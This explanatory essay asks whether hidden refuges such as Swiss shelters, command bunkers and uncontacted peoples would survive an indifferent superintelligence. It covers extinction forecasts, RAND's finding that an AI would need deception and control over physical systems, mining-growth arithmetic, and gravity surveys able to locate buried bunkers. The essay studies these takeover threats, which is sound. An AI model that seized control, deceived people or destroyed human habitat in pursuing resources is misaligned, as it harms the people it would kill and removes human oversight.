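# Incidental discovery and destruction of hidden refuges by AI resource extraction

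## What refuges are built to survive

A refuge is a place where a small group of people could survive a global catastrophe, such as a bunker, mine, submarine, island or isolated settlement. Governments and private buyers have built bunkers mostly with nuclear war in mind. Since the 2000s, a small academic literature has asked which other disasters refuges would help against. One candidate is a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and with goals its makers did not intend. Some people expect a few survivors to live through such a takeover in hiding, since an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to hunt down the last of them. Others expect the AI to destroy the hiding places without looking for them, by mining, draining or building over them in the course of other work.

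Both views concern an indifferent AI, one that neither seeks people's deaths nor gives any weight to their survival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) centres on the related claim that an AI catastrophe requires no consciousness, hostility or explicit intention to harm. The idea is older, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two well-known versions. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote that the more likely danger was an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal with the resources they use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote of such an AI that "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

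A hostile AI looks for people in refuges, but an indifferent one may still find them or destroy their refuge while doing other work. Incidental discovery is finding a refuge during work that has another purpose, such as when a survey for copper ore shows an air-filled chamber under a hill. Incidental destruction is destroying a refuge as a by-product of such work, whether or not anything noticed it first. For example, a pit that removes the whole hill also destroys the chamber.

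### The refuges that exist

Switzerland has the densest network of fallout shelters. De Thier (2026), in *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running*, counts around 370,000, about 5,000 of them public, with room for more than nine million people, or about 25 per shelter. A typical shelter is a room only a few metres underground, behind a heavy armoured door, with bunk beds, a cooker, a shower and a dry toilet. The Sonnenberg bunker in Lucerne is much larger, with a planned capacity of 20,000. Schmitz (2026), in *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers than any*, describes it as the largest underground nuclear bunker in the world.

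A refuge's endurance is how long it could keep people alive without outside supplies, which is separate from how many people it can hold. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, by the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015), lists figures for several kinds of refuge, including 4.5 months of food and basic fuel for the Swiss communal bunkers.

At least nine countries, including Canada, Sweden, Russia and the United States, have deeper command bunkers meant to keep a government working after a nuclear strike. Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado sits under several hundred metres of granite. The US government keeps much about these sites secret, reportedly even from members of Congress, so outsiders don't know how many exist and know little about their capacity or stores. A bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia stayed hidden until a journalist exposed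 it in 1992, which Beckstead takes as a hint that others may still be secret. He also doubts that the occupants would have time to get inside after a missile warning, and notes that Mount Weather, one of the best known of these bunkers, began as an all-male facility, which would be a poor basis for repopulation.

Private companies also sell shelters. Radius Engineering advertises underground units that support 8 to 200 adults for six months to five years. By 2010 it had built 1,100, and it estimated that 10,000 people on three continents had access to one. Vivos was planning sites that would each hold 1,000 people and a year of food. These figures come from the sellers, and five years is an outlier. According to Beckstead, government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food. A nuclear submarine can last somewhat more than 90 days.

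Some isolated peoples live in refuges that nobody built. The advocacy group Survival International counts more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples who prefer to be left alone. They have no armoured doors or stockpiles, and they don't depend on the supply chains that a catastrophe would cut. They can survive for as long as their forest or island feeds them.

### Disasters that pass

RAND (2024), a US policy research institute, assessed six global hazards for the Department of Homeland Security: nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change and AI. The first four are bounded disasters, meaning that their danger fades with time. Radioactive isotopes decay, soot and dust settle out of the air, and fewer people are left for a virus to infect. The shelter itself stays physically intact unless a warhead hits it at the start.

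The occupants therefore survive if the refuge's endurance (E) exceeds the duration of the danger outside (D). The durations below are round figures from climate modelling and the historical record.

| Disaster | What has to pass | Approximate duration | Stores that outlast it at full occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war: fallout | Radiation outdoors | Weeks | Nearly all |
| Nuclear war: winter | Soot that dims the sun and ruins harvests | About ten years | None on the public record |
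| Asteroid impact on the scale that ended the dinosaurs | Darkness that stops plant growth, then cold | Up to two years of darkness, ten or more of cold | Five-year shelters for the darkness, none for the cold |
| Supervolcano | Sulphur haze and cooling | Several years, perhaps ten | Five-year shelters, if the cooling is brief |
| Pandemic | Waves of infection | One to three years | Shelters with stores for several years |

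Most shelter designers planned mainly for fallout, which fades fast. By the usual rule of thumb, the dose rate drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. After 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 hours, or about two weeks, it is a thousandth of its level at one hour. Swiss stores last 4.5 months, which is nearly ten times as long as those two weeks but less than a twentieth of a ten-year winter.

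A site with one year's food for 1,000 people could feed its occupants for ten years if only 100 people came. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that a permanently occupied refuge of 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances, although so small a group would need thousands of years to repopulate the Earth. A nuclear winter also may not kill everyone outside the refuges. Beckstead points to grain stockpiles, livestock, fisheries and wild animals as food sources, and to the eruption of Toba about 74,000 years ago as the closest precedent for a global food crisis. Humanity's ancestors survived many eruptions of that kind over tens of millions of years without bunkers.

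A disaster can be temporary and still outlast a refuge's stored food. The physicist Leó Szilárd suggested in 1950 that a nuclear bomb with a cobalt casing could spread cobalt-60, an isotope with a half-life of 5.26 years. Nobody is known to have built such a bomb, and Beckstead thinks it implausible that one could spread its fallout evenly enough to kill everyone. But the radiation would take ten half-lives, or about 53 years, to fall a thousandfold, and no known food stockpile would last nearly that long.

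Past that point a refuge has to produce its own food. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, set surface-independence as the highest standard, meaning that a refuge underground, under water or in space needs nothing from the Earth's surface. It could grow plants under lamps or synthesise food chemically, which takes less energy but produces less appealing food. It would also need a way to shed its waste heat. They also want the refuge to be secret, to protect its occupants from desperate, hungry people left outside after the catastrophe. Hiding from those people is very different from hiding from a planet-wide mineral survey.

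### Where runaway AI fits

Beckstead treats building a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will then have some advantage that lets them help civilisation recover when people outside could not have done so alone. If any of these conditions fails, he sees no distinctively strong case for building the refuge.

He then goes through the proposed catastrophes and removes those that fail the second or third condition. Some do too little damage. Earthquakes, for example, seem unable to get much stronger than magnitude 9.6, because rock breaks before it can store more strain, and the Chilean earthquake of about that size in 1960 was nowhere near a global catastrophe. He lists climate change, gamma-ray bursts and supernovae as catastrophes that do such lasting damage to the environment that the occupants would have nothing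 to come out to. Others are too destructive for anyone in a refuge to survive. The remaining catastrophes are mainly food crises and social collapse, where he finds that refuges might add isolation and coordination but little else.

Beckstead classes runaway AI with alien invasion as a catastrophe too destructive for refuges to survive, because both involve "very powerful hostile forces" that would have little trouble destroying any survivors. This reasoning applies to an AI that aims to kill people, but not to an indifferent AI, which might have the power to destroy a refuge and never use it for that purpose. Putting an indifferent AI in the same class requires a further argument that its ordinary activities would destroy refuges, and Beckstead does not supply one.

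Beckstead's list of catastrophes too complete for a refuge to survive includes one closer to AI resource extraction. This is global ecophagy, the "grey goo" scenario in which tiny self-replicating machines consume the living world. The machines kill by using up what people are made of and live on, without any hostility, and an expanding AI economy of machines that build more machines would share that structure. But Beckstead says only that refuges "probably" could not survive ecophagy. He does not discuss how deep or how fast the machines would dig, which would matter for a bunker under several hundred metres of rock.

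An indifferent AI also makes the third condition harder to meet. Occupants who emerge after a nuclear winter would find a damaged planet that nobody controls, whereas after an AI takeover the planet would be under the AI's control. Even a refuge that no machine ever touched could fail Beckstead's test, because its occupants might have no opportunity to rebuild. A small number of people could survive for a long time without civilisation ever recovering. People who argue about whether an AI takeover would "leave survivors" often mean bare survival, which is a weaker standard than Beckstead's.

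### The case that some people would survive

The best-known version of the argument that some people would survive comes from forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people estimated the chances of catastrophes and debated their estimates in teams. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on geopolitical questions, and 89 were experts. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The tournament counted any fall in the world population below 5,000, or about one person in 1.6 million, as extinction.

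*Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the explainer site AISafety.info, quotes one participant who thought that perhaps the most common argument for a low estimate was that killing all but so few people is "incredibly difficult". The teams gave examples. About two million people live in the Sahara, and uncontacted peoples alone number perhaps ten thousand, twice the threshold. One team argued that an AI at war with its human rivals would have no more reason to exterminate villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons, since neither could threaten it. Another thought that even an AI bent on turning the world into paperclips would not bother to search every small island.

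The argument is that finding and killing each person takes more resources as the survivors become fewer and more scattered. The AI also gains less from each further death, because the people who are left have no weapons, factories or computers with which to oppose it. At some point the resources needed outweigh the gain and the AI stops, with more than 5,000 people still alive. The forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the doubt in them was about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. The argument about scattered populations does not depend on that, because it is meant to apply even to an AI that has already defeated humanity.

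In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews the proposed causes of human extinction and finds that all of them would require events that are historically very improbable or unprecedented. But a takeover by a superintelligence would be unprecedented, so the long record of human survival is only weak evidence about it.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is the most detailed attempt to test the argument. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to wipe out, then tried to refute it by three routes.

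The world's nuclear arsenals hold a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all usable farmland. Even strikes on the most fuel-rich places on Earth would send less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens came closer to killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The obstacle was again people in hiding, since some communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to reach them by other means.

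The third route, deliberate heating of the planet, did threaten the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on the surface habitable. In the endurance test, this sets D at centuries or more, making heating the only one of the three routes that no stockpile of food could outlast.

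The team identified from these cases four things that an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The first requirement matters most for refuges. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as finding extinction implausible by these routes "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Vermeer likewise writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If that held generally, an indifferent AI would leave survivors.

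There are good reasons to doubt the study's finding that extinction takes intent. Two of the three routes it examined are weapons, and the third is the deliberate use of industrial gases as a weapon. Nobody launches 12,000 warheads or releases a set of engineered plagues as a by-product of making something else, so a study of these routes was bound to reach that conclusion. It did not examine mining and construction on a planetary scale.

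According to The Sociable, the report treated intent as necessary in the case of heat-trapping gases because production on such a scale would have to be hidden from human observers. After a takeover, it would not need to be hidden, because any observers left would be unable to stop it. Aluminium smelters already release small amounts of such gases, the perfluorocarbons, as an unwanted by-product. Whether an AI economy would release hundreds of millions of tonnes is an open question that depends on its chemistry and scale, not on whether the AI intends harm.

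Another weakness is the assumption that the killing has to come first. Conquerors seldom kill most of a population in order to rule it. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's roughly nine million people, or about one in 8,000. An AI that gained control in a similar way would meet two of RAND's four requirements, physical control and independence from human maintainers, before it had to deal with the last survivors. It would then have little further need to deceive anyone, and no deadline. RAND's scenarios show how hard it is to kill everyone in one campaign while people can still fight back, which is harder than reaching a few scattered groups over the following century.

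### Side effects

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies directly to the forecasters. It accepts their main premise, that an AI might not go out of its way to target remote people who posed no threat, at least as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation, but argues that this would not save them. A misaligned superintelligence with uncontested control could expand its industry exponentially, with much shorter doubling times than the human economy has had. Nuclear explosions are limited by their blast radius and pandemics by antibodies, but a technological civilisation has no such natural limit short of the matter and energy available in the solar system. The side effects of its expansion could include a surface covered with factories and power plants, air too hot to live in, or a planet taken apart for raw materials.

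If an AI digs up a valley for its ore, killing the people who live there takes no extra effort. The forecasters, however, assume that reaching the last survivors would take extra effort, which the AI would have to justify by some gain from their deaths. Scattering protects people well against a hunter, but much less against a process that is going everywhere anyway. A few tournament participants recognized this. One team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, with no concern for the effect on living things.

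Industrial expansion also changes the endurance test. In a bounded disaster, the danger shrinks while the occupants wait, so every additional month of food improves their position. The danger from industrial expansion grows over time and its duration, D, has no end, so no endurance, E, is long enough. Extra food still lets the occupants wait longer, but conditions outside will be worse when it runs out.

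*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* lists several exceptions to the reply. People could live if nobody builds a superintelligence, if its makers align or control it, if someone stops it partway, or if it ends up caring about people even slightly. The reply also depends on the expansion consuming the Earth. Some of the tournament's forecasters doubted that it would, arguing that far more resources lie off the planet than on it and that machines would have an advantage in space. An AI that took most of its material from asteroids might leave much of the crust alone. Even if an AI could grow without limit, concluding that it would dig here requires assuming that it would exploit the Earth early because the Earth is close at hand. That is plausible, since the first factories would have to stand somewhere, but the page gives no argument for it.

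It also gives no dates. "In the end, human life will die out" could mean in ten years or in ten thousand, and the timing makes more difference for some refuges than for others. A Swiss basement with 4.5 months of food would run out long before a slow expansion reached it. An uncontacted people, or the kind of self-sufficient refuge that Baum and colleagues describe, has no such food limit, so how long it lasts depends on how fast the machines spread and how deep they dig.

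## How much of the crust an expanding AI economy would dig up

An indifferent AI would dig up the Earth only if it had a use for the material. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that it probably would. He reasons that more energy and matter help with most goals, so such an AI will take whatever yields more resources than collecting it uses up. Soares answers the objection that most resources lie in space by pointing out that the AI can use both the Sun and the Earth. It has a reason to leave the Earth alone only if exploiting it would take more resources than it yields.

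His example is the energy in living things. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere would release ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't redone the calculation in years. This is roughly right. Land plants average some 6 kilograms of dry matter per square metre, which would release about 110 megajoules, while a day's sunlight at ground level delivers perhaps 16 megajoules. Burning all the plants on land would therefore release about as much energy as the land receives from a week of sunlight. An AI in a great hurry might burn them for that energy, which would kill an uncontacted people living in the forest. Granite doesn't burn, so the AI would open a bunker under several hundred metres of it only if it had another reason to dig, such as wanting the rock itself.

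In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky describe an AI consuming the Earth for resources as the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI, but they give no quantities or dates.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the energy in the biosphere is a rounding error. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's growth by "more like a month than a year", a delay so short that even a faint preference for sparing people could outweigh it. But he agreed that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. He said an AI might hurry because it was fighting other AIs, and a lead of a few days might decide which of them got most of the resources. It might also be impatient,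 or want the Earth in particular as the site of a giant data centre. Soares doubts there would be long resource wars, because he expects one AI to win quickly.

### Asteroids, Mercury and a head start

The asteroid belt weighs about 2.4 billion billion tonnes, only six times as much as the top kilometre of rock under the Earth's land. Mercury is a better candidate for mining because it has about 800 times as much material as that top kilometre and gets sunlight nearly seven times as strong as the Earth's.

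Mercury's weaker gravity also makes it a better source than Earth of material for use in space. Launching a tonne out of Earth's gravity takes at least 17 megawatt-hours, slightly more than smelting a tonne of aluminium. It takes about 2.5 megawatt-hours from Mercury and almost no energy from most asteroids. An AI that wanted a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would therefore do better to build it from Mercury's material than from Earth's. For machines that stay on Earth, local rock is the better source because it doesn't have to be brought from space.

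Mining on the Earth also has a head start over mining on Mercury. Suppose an AI landed a factory on Mercury that could dig 1,000 tonnes a year and copy itself. To match the 100 billion tonnes a year that people already extract on the Earth, its output would have to grow a hundred-million-fold, or about 27 doublings. If both economies doubled every year, machines on the Earth would have dug through the whole top kilometre of land before Mercury reached that rate. Starting with a factory a thousand times larger would save only ten doublings. Mining on Mercury would overtake mining on the Earth early only if Mercury's economy doubled much faster, which strong sunlight might allow, or if something held back growth on the Earth.

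Cheaper material in space is a good reason to expect most of an AI's industry to end up there, but a weaker reason to expect Earth to escape large-scale mining in the first decades, when nearly all the mines, smelters and power stations are still on Earth.

Recycling is an even weaker objection. An economy of constant size could in principle run on its own scrap, but a growing one produces too little, because its scrap comes from a time when it was smaller. If machines last ten years and the economy doubles yearly, perfect recycling of every worn-out machine supplies about a thousandth of the material that new machines need (1 in 2¹⁰). Efficiency gains can't stop material use from growing either, unless they continue as fast as the economy grows. The UN-hosted International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) estimates that better policy could cut the projected growth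 in human resource use by a third. If an economy doubles every year, growth would offset even a one-off cut of a third in all its material use in about seven months.

The objection that matters most is that the AI may not want to expand. Soares's argument applies only if more resources would serve the AI's goals better. An AI that wanted to keep one laboratory running, or to finish a task and stop, might need only a modest stock of machines. It could still build more as insurance against accidents or rivals, though insurance against a defeated humanity would hardly require a planet's worth of rock. The rest of the arithmetic applies only to AIs whose goals have no natural stopping point, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many possible AIs have such goals.

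### From ore to ordinary rock

Miners today remove very little of the crust because they look for ore, which is rock where geological processes have concentrated a useful metal. An ore's grade is the fraction of that metal in it. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on how fast an automated economy could grow, examines what happens as grades fall. Its basic rule is that halving the grade doubles the cost of mining a tonne of metal, because miners have to dig up twice as much rock.

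Copper mines dug ore containing about 2% copper in 1900 and dig ore containing about 0.5% now, so producing a tonne of copper takes 200 tonnes of ore instead of 50. In Chile, copper ore grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46%. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would mine ore containing about 0.15% copper, at 3.3 times the present capital cost.

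The rule stops holding at a copper grade of about 0.1%. Above that grade, copper forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate after grinding the rock finely enough. Below it, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of common silicate minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the crystals chemically. The geologist Brian Skinner described this "mineralogical barrier" in 1976. Crossing it multiplies the energy needed by an estimated 100 to 1,000. Nickel, zinc, tin, lead and gold have a similar barrier.

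Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and titanium don't have the barrier that copper does. They are so abundant that ordinary rock is a poor ore of several of them at once, and their grades decline smoothly down to the crustal average. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the crust, so 12.5 tonnes of average rock contain a tonne of it. Grinding rock to powder takes very roughly 15 kilowatt-hours a tonne, or about 190 for the 12.5 tonnes. Smelting the aluminium takes about 15,000, so digging and grinding account for very little of the energy used. Smelters use bauxite, a richer ore, mainly because separating aluminium from silicates takes extra chemistry and energy, and cheap enough energy would remove most of that advantage. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring, though the wires have to be thicker, so an AI short of copper could mostly avoid the barrier by using aluminium instead.

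Refuges would be in much more danger if the economy switched from ore to ordinary rock. Binder cites world iron ore resources of more than 800 billion tonnes, which is about two millionths of the top kilometre of land. An economy that mined only known ore bodies would leave nearly every refuge undisturbed, except those in old mines.

Yet ore wouldn't last long in a fast-growing economy. If iron ore extraction doubled every year from today's 2.5 billion tonnes, it would use up 800 billion tonnes in about eight years. At the same growth rate, bauxite would last about seven years by the larger estimates. By then, the machines would have dug less than a ten-thousandth of the top kilometre and would need to find more ore, turn to common rock, or leave for space. Binder's analysis doesn't extend this far. He calls iron "geologically unconstrained at any plausible scaling factor", and his mineral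 tables stop at an economy ten times the size of today's.

### Heat and pressure at depth

The deepest mine, the Mponeng gold mine in South Africa, goes down about four kilometres. The rock there reaches roughly 66 °C, and the operators pump a slurry of ice underground to keep the air bearable. The deepest borehole, Russia's Kola Superdeep Borehole, reached 12,262 metres in 1989 but is only 23 centimetres wide. Its drillers had expected about 100 °C at the bottom but found 180 °C. At that temperature the rock behaved more like a plastic than a solid and kept closing the hole.

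In ordinary continental crust, the temperature rises by 25 to 30 °C per kilometre. Where the surface averages 10 °C, rock a kilometre down is at 35 to 40 °C. People can't lose body heat in saturated air at 35 °C, and die after some hours in it. A refuge without powerful refrigeration must therefore lie within about a kilometre of the surface, or perhaps two in old, cool crust like South Africa's. With refrigeration, people have worked as deep as four kilometres, far below any of the command bunkers, in a mine that depends on constant power and maintenance.

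The weight of the rock above adds about 26 megapascals of pressure, or 260 atmospheres, per kilometre of depth. The wall of a round tunnel is under about twice the surrounding pressure, so at four kilometres it is under about 210 megapascals, close to what breaks strong granite. This is why rock bursts, in which a wall breaks explosively into the tunnel, occur in deep mines.

These conditions limit people more than machines. Robots don't need breathable air and can work in more heat than miners can. An AI mining all the rock could also dig from the top down, which removes the weight above each layer before the machines reach it and lets the hot rock cool in the open. Raising a tonne of rock by one kilometre takes at least 2.7 kilowatt-hours, a fraction of the energy needed to grind it. Depth does make narrow underground mining more expensive. Binder reports that coal costs about twice as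 much to mine at 1,000 metres as at 200. China's coal mines average 600 metres deep and still go about 15 metres deeper every year, because the coal is worth the expense.

### Digging out the top kilometre

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land. The top kilometre of crust beneath it has a mass of about 4 × 10¹⁷ tonnes, at a density of 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre.

People extract 106 billion tonnes of material a year, according to the International Resource Panel, up from 30 billion in 1970. The total includes crops and wood, which don't come from the crust, but leaves out most of the waste rock that miners move to reach ore, so 100 billion tonnes is a rough estimate of how much people dig up each year. At that rate, digging up the top kilometre of the world's land would take 4 million years.

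With growth, the sum changes completely. Let M be the mass to remove, R the present yearly extraction and T the doubling time, the time in which extraction becomes twice as large. If growth is smooth, the time needed is

(T ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + ln 2 × M ÷ (R × T)).

*Global Resources Outlook 2024*, a summary by the French climate association Climate Chance, reports that material use has recently grown by more than 2.3% a year, which means it doubles about every 30 years. If that growth continues (T = 30), the formula gives about 500 years before the top kilometre is used up. The panel's own projection, a rise of 60% by 2060, is slower and would extend this to around 900 years. With T = 1, the top kilometre would last about 21 years.

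The machines have removed only 0.04% of the layer after ten of those 21 years, and 1% after almost 15. They dig half of it in the final year. People in a refuge who judged the danger by how much of the landscape remained would see almost no change for a decade and then have very few years left.

An AI could dig that first 1% as kilometre-deep pits covering 1% of the land, which would miss 99 out of 100 refuges placed at random. Or it could strip the top ten metres of all land, which would destroy every basement shelter in Switzerland, along with every forest and village. Existing mines are more like the pits, because ore comes in compact bodies. An AI that processed common rock would have less reason to dig deep before it had used the easy material at the surface, though it might still dig deep beside its existing power stations to save on transport.

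The estimated time depends almost entirely on the doubling time and on how long the doubling can continue. The starting rate and the depth matter much less. With yearly doubling, starting at 50 billion tonnes a year instead of 100 billion adds one year, and digging four kilometres down, to the floor of the deepest mine, adds only two.

### How fast machines could double

Binder's estimate of the doubling time starts from US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Most of a modern economy's output goes to consumption, because extra factories are useless without workers to staff them. If factories could also make robots to staff them, all of the output could go into more factories. Binder asks how fast such an economy could grow with full automation but no other new technology.

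The method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and is simple for an economy with one product. Each year's output has to replace the inputs it uses up and the equipment that wears out. The rest becomes new capital, so the growth rate is the leftover share divided by the capital needed per unit of yearly output. In an invented example, if producing a dollar of output requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, uses up 50 cents of inputs and wears out 5 cents' worth of the equipment, the economy grows at 0.45 ÷ 0.8 = 0.56 a year and doubles in about 15 months. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once, looking for the mix that can grow together at the highest steady rate. That mix has about 16 times the present share of machinery and 11 times the share of primary metals.

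The economy's estimated doubling time is 1.1 years if labour is free and factories run as they do now. Including the cost of robots, at $30,000 each, and the computing to run them barely slows growth, since a robot working around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. Doubling the cost of mining and fossil fuels slows growth a little more, and allowing time for construction slows it further. With all of these included, the economy doubles every 14 months if plants run as hard as in a wartime emergency, and every nine months if they never stop. Tables for other rich countries give broadly similar results.

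Growth wouldn't start at that pace, because the present economy makes the wrong mix of goods for it. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the changeover and finds that energy output, the slowest of the essential sectors to grow, takes about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. Machinery and metals double within months. This slow start would add at most four or five years to the time needed to dig up the top kilometre.

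Binder cites a 2025 analysis by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar and another by the research group Epoch AI as giving similar results under full automation. Some people expect much faster growth once the technology improves. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week, with an industrial explosion that moves from human workers directed by AI to self-copying machines and finally to atomically precise manufacturing. At that rate, the formula would give about half a year to dig up the top kilometre, which isn't credible because grinding that much rock would alone take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in four years.

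The table shows how many years it would take to strip all land from the surface down to a given depth, at several doubling times. The recent human doubling time is thirty years. Two years is roughly the slow end of Binder's range for an economy running on solar and nuclear power, and nine months is his figure for plants that run nonstop.

| Depth removed | Doubling every 30 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every 9 months |
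|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 295 | 28 | 15 | 11 |
| 100 metres | 395 | 34 | 18 | 14 |
| 500 metres | 465 | 39 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 kilometre | 495 | 41 | 21 | 16 |
| 4 kilometres | 555 | 45 | 23 | 18 |

At a one-year doubling time, a bunker under 500 metres of rock outlasts a basement shelter by five to six years. That extra time is worth having, but it is short given how much deeper the bunker is.

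### What could stop the growth early

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder reads this as an unstated prediction that full automation won't happen. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to the Effective Altruism Forum fairly objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. Part of that uncertainty doesn't matter for refuges, because RAND's extinction scenarios require an AI that could keep running without human maintainers, and such an AI would already have automated a good deal of industry. It is still uncertain whether the AI would reinvest nearly everything it made, and for how long.

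In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers several limits on growth that come from humans. Governments might forbid the robots, although he thinks competition between countries would make a ban hard to keep. People would want to consume part of the output, and an economy that reinvested only half would double every 20 months. Some jobs might be hard to automate, but even if people had to do one task in 20, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. None of these limits would apply to an AI that had already taken over and could do every necessary job itself.

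Material limits would remain, and oil is the tightest. People have extracted about half of the recoverable total, and Binder finds that the rest would not be enough to build an economy five times the present size. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, slows growth without ending it. Metals matter less, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if iron ore and several other metal ores took 20 times as much capital to mine, the economy's doubling time in his model would lengthen from about ten and a half months to 13.

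But these results cover only the first few doublings, and digging up the crust would take many more. By the time the economy had dug up 1% of the top kilometre, it would be extracting nearly 28,000 times as much each year as people do now, and by the time it finished the kilometre, almost 3 million times as much. Input-output tables from 2017 can't show whether anything could grow that far. At the final rate, grinding the rock would take more than twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so waste heat alone would end yearly doubling before then.

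Room on the land surface would run short too. The top ten metres of land contain about 27 tonnes of rock per square metre. If all of it became buildings and machines, they would cover every continent with more than half as much weight per square metre as the Empire State Building puts on its plot. Digging up the full kilometre would produce a hundred times as much material. Most of that would have to go back into the ground as waste or leave the planet, which would take 17 megawatt-hours per tonne. An economy big enough to need all that material would by then have strong reasons to build on Mercury.

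Growth on the Earth would therefore probably level off after somewhere between a few doublings and 21, and how long the crust lasted would depend on the rate of extraction at that point. If extraction stopped growing at ten times the present rate, the top kilometre would take 400,000 years to dig up, and at a thousand times, about 4,000 years. If growth continued until year 15 and extraction then held steady, the remaining 99% of the top kilometre would last about 140 years.

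## What a survey of the whole planet would reveal underground

Mining companies survey ground before they dig because surveying is much cheaper. An indifferent AI that wanted the crust's metals would have the same reason to survey first, and it could finish the survey decades before the digging. Its map of the rock might therefore show a refuge long before any machine came near. How likely that is depends on the refuge's size and depth, and on the kind of instrument used, since each kind measures a different property of the rock.

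### Gravity

Gravity is slightly weaker above a hollow, because air has replaced heavy rock. A gravimeter measures the difference in microgals, each about a billionth of the Earth's normal gravity. Directly above a hollow sphere, gravity falls by

G × m ÷ z²,

where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the missing rock and z is the depth of the sphere's centre. An empty sphere with a radius of 10 metres, in rock of 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, is missing about 11,300 tonnes. If its centre is 100 metres down, it weakens gravity by about 7.5 microgal. Good field instruments repeat their readings to within about 5, so they could just detect it. At 500 metres the effect is 0.3 microgal, far too small for a single reading.

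Some surveyors instead measure the gravity gradient, which is how fast gravity changes with height. Its unit is the eötvös (E), a tenth of a microgal per metre. The gradient shows the edges of a hollow more sharply, but a hollow's effect on it fades with the cube of the depth, while the effect on gravity itself fades with the square. The table gives both effects for the sphere and for two invented refuges, each treated as one compact hollow: a basement shelter of 5 by 5 by 2.5 metres in soil, and a command bunker with 200,000 cubic metres of tunnels. The width is measured across the ground where the drop is at least half its maximum.

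| Hollow | Depth of centre | Drop in gravity | Width | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basement shelter | 4 m | 47 microgal | 6 m | 230 E |
| Sphere, 10 m radius | 50 m | 30 microgal | 77 m | 12 E |
| Sphere, 10 m radius | 100 m | 7.5 microgal | 150 m | 1.5 E |
| Sphere, 10 m radius | 500 m | 0.3 microgal | 770 m | 0.01 E |
| Command bunker | 500 m | 14 microgal | 770 m | 0.6 E |

A large bunker half a kilometre down is easier to detect than the sphere at 100 metres. The basement produces the strongest signal of all, but over such a small area that a coarse survey would usually miss it.

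### A gravity map of all land

Surveying the world's 149 million square kilometres of land on a 100-metre grid would take about 15 billion readings. A million robots taking 100 readings a day would finish in about 150 days. At the $30,000 per robot that Binder assumes, they would cost $30 billion excluding instruments, a small sum for an economy that doubles every year.

The first pass would produce far more false alarms than refuges. With a random error of 5 microgal, about one reading in 15 would show a drop of 7.5 microgal or more by chance, which would give a billion false alarms. A 7.5-microgal threshold would also miss half of the spheres directly under a reading, and more than half of those between grid points. The AI could then take 25 more readings at each suspicious point, which would cut the random error to 1 microgal and occupy the same machines for another 250 days.

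Repeating a measurement doesn't remove all errors. Raising a gravimeter by one centimetre lowers its reading by 3 microgal, so surveyors have to know the height of each point to about a centimetre. They also have to subtract the pull of nearby hills and buildings, which is hardest in the mountains, where governments often build command bunkers.

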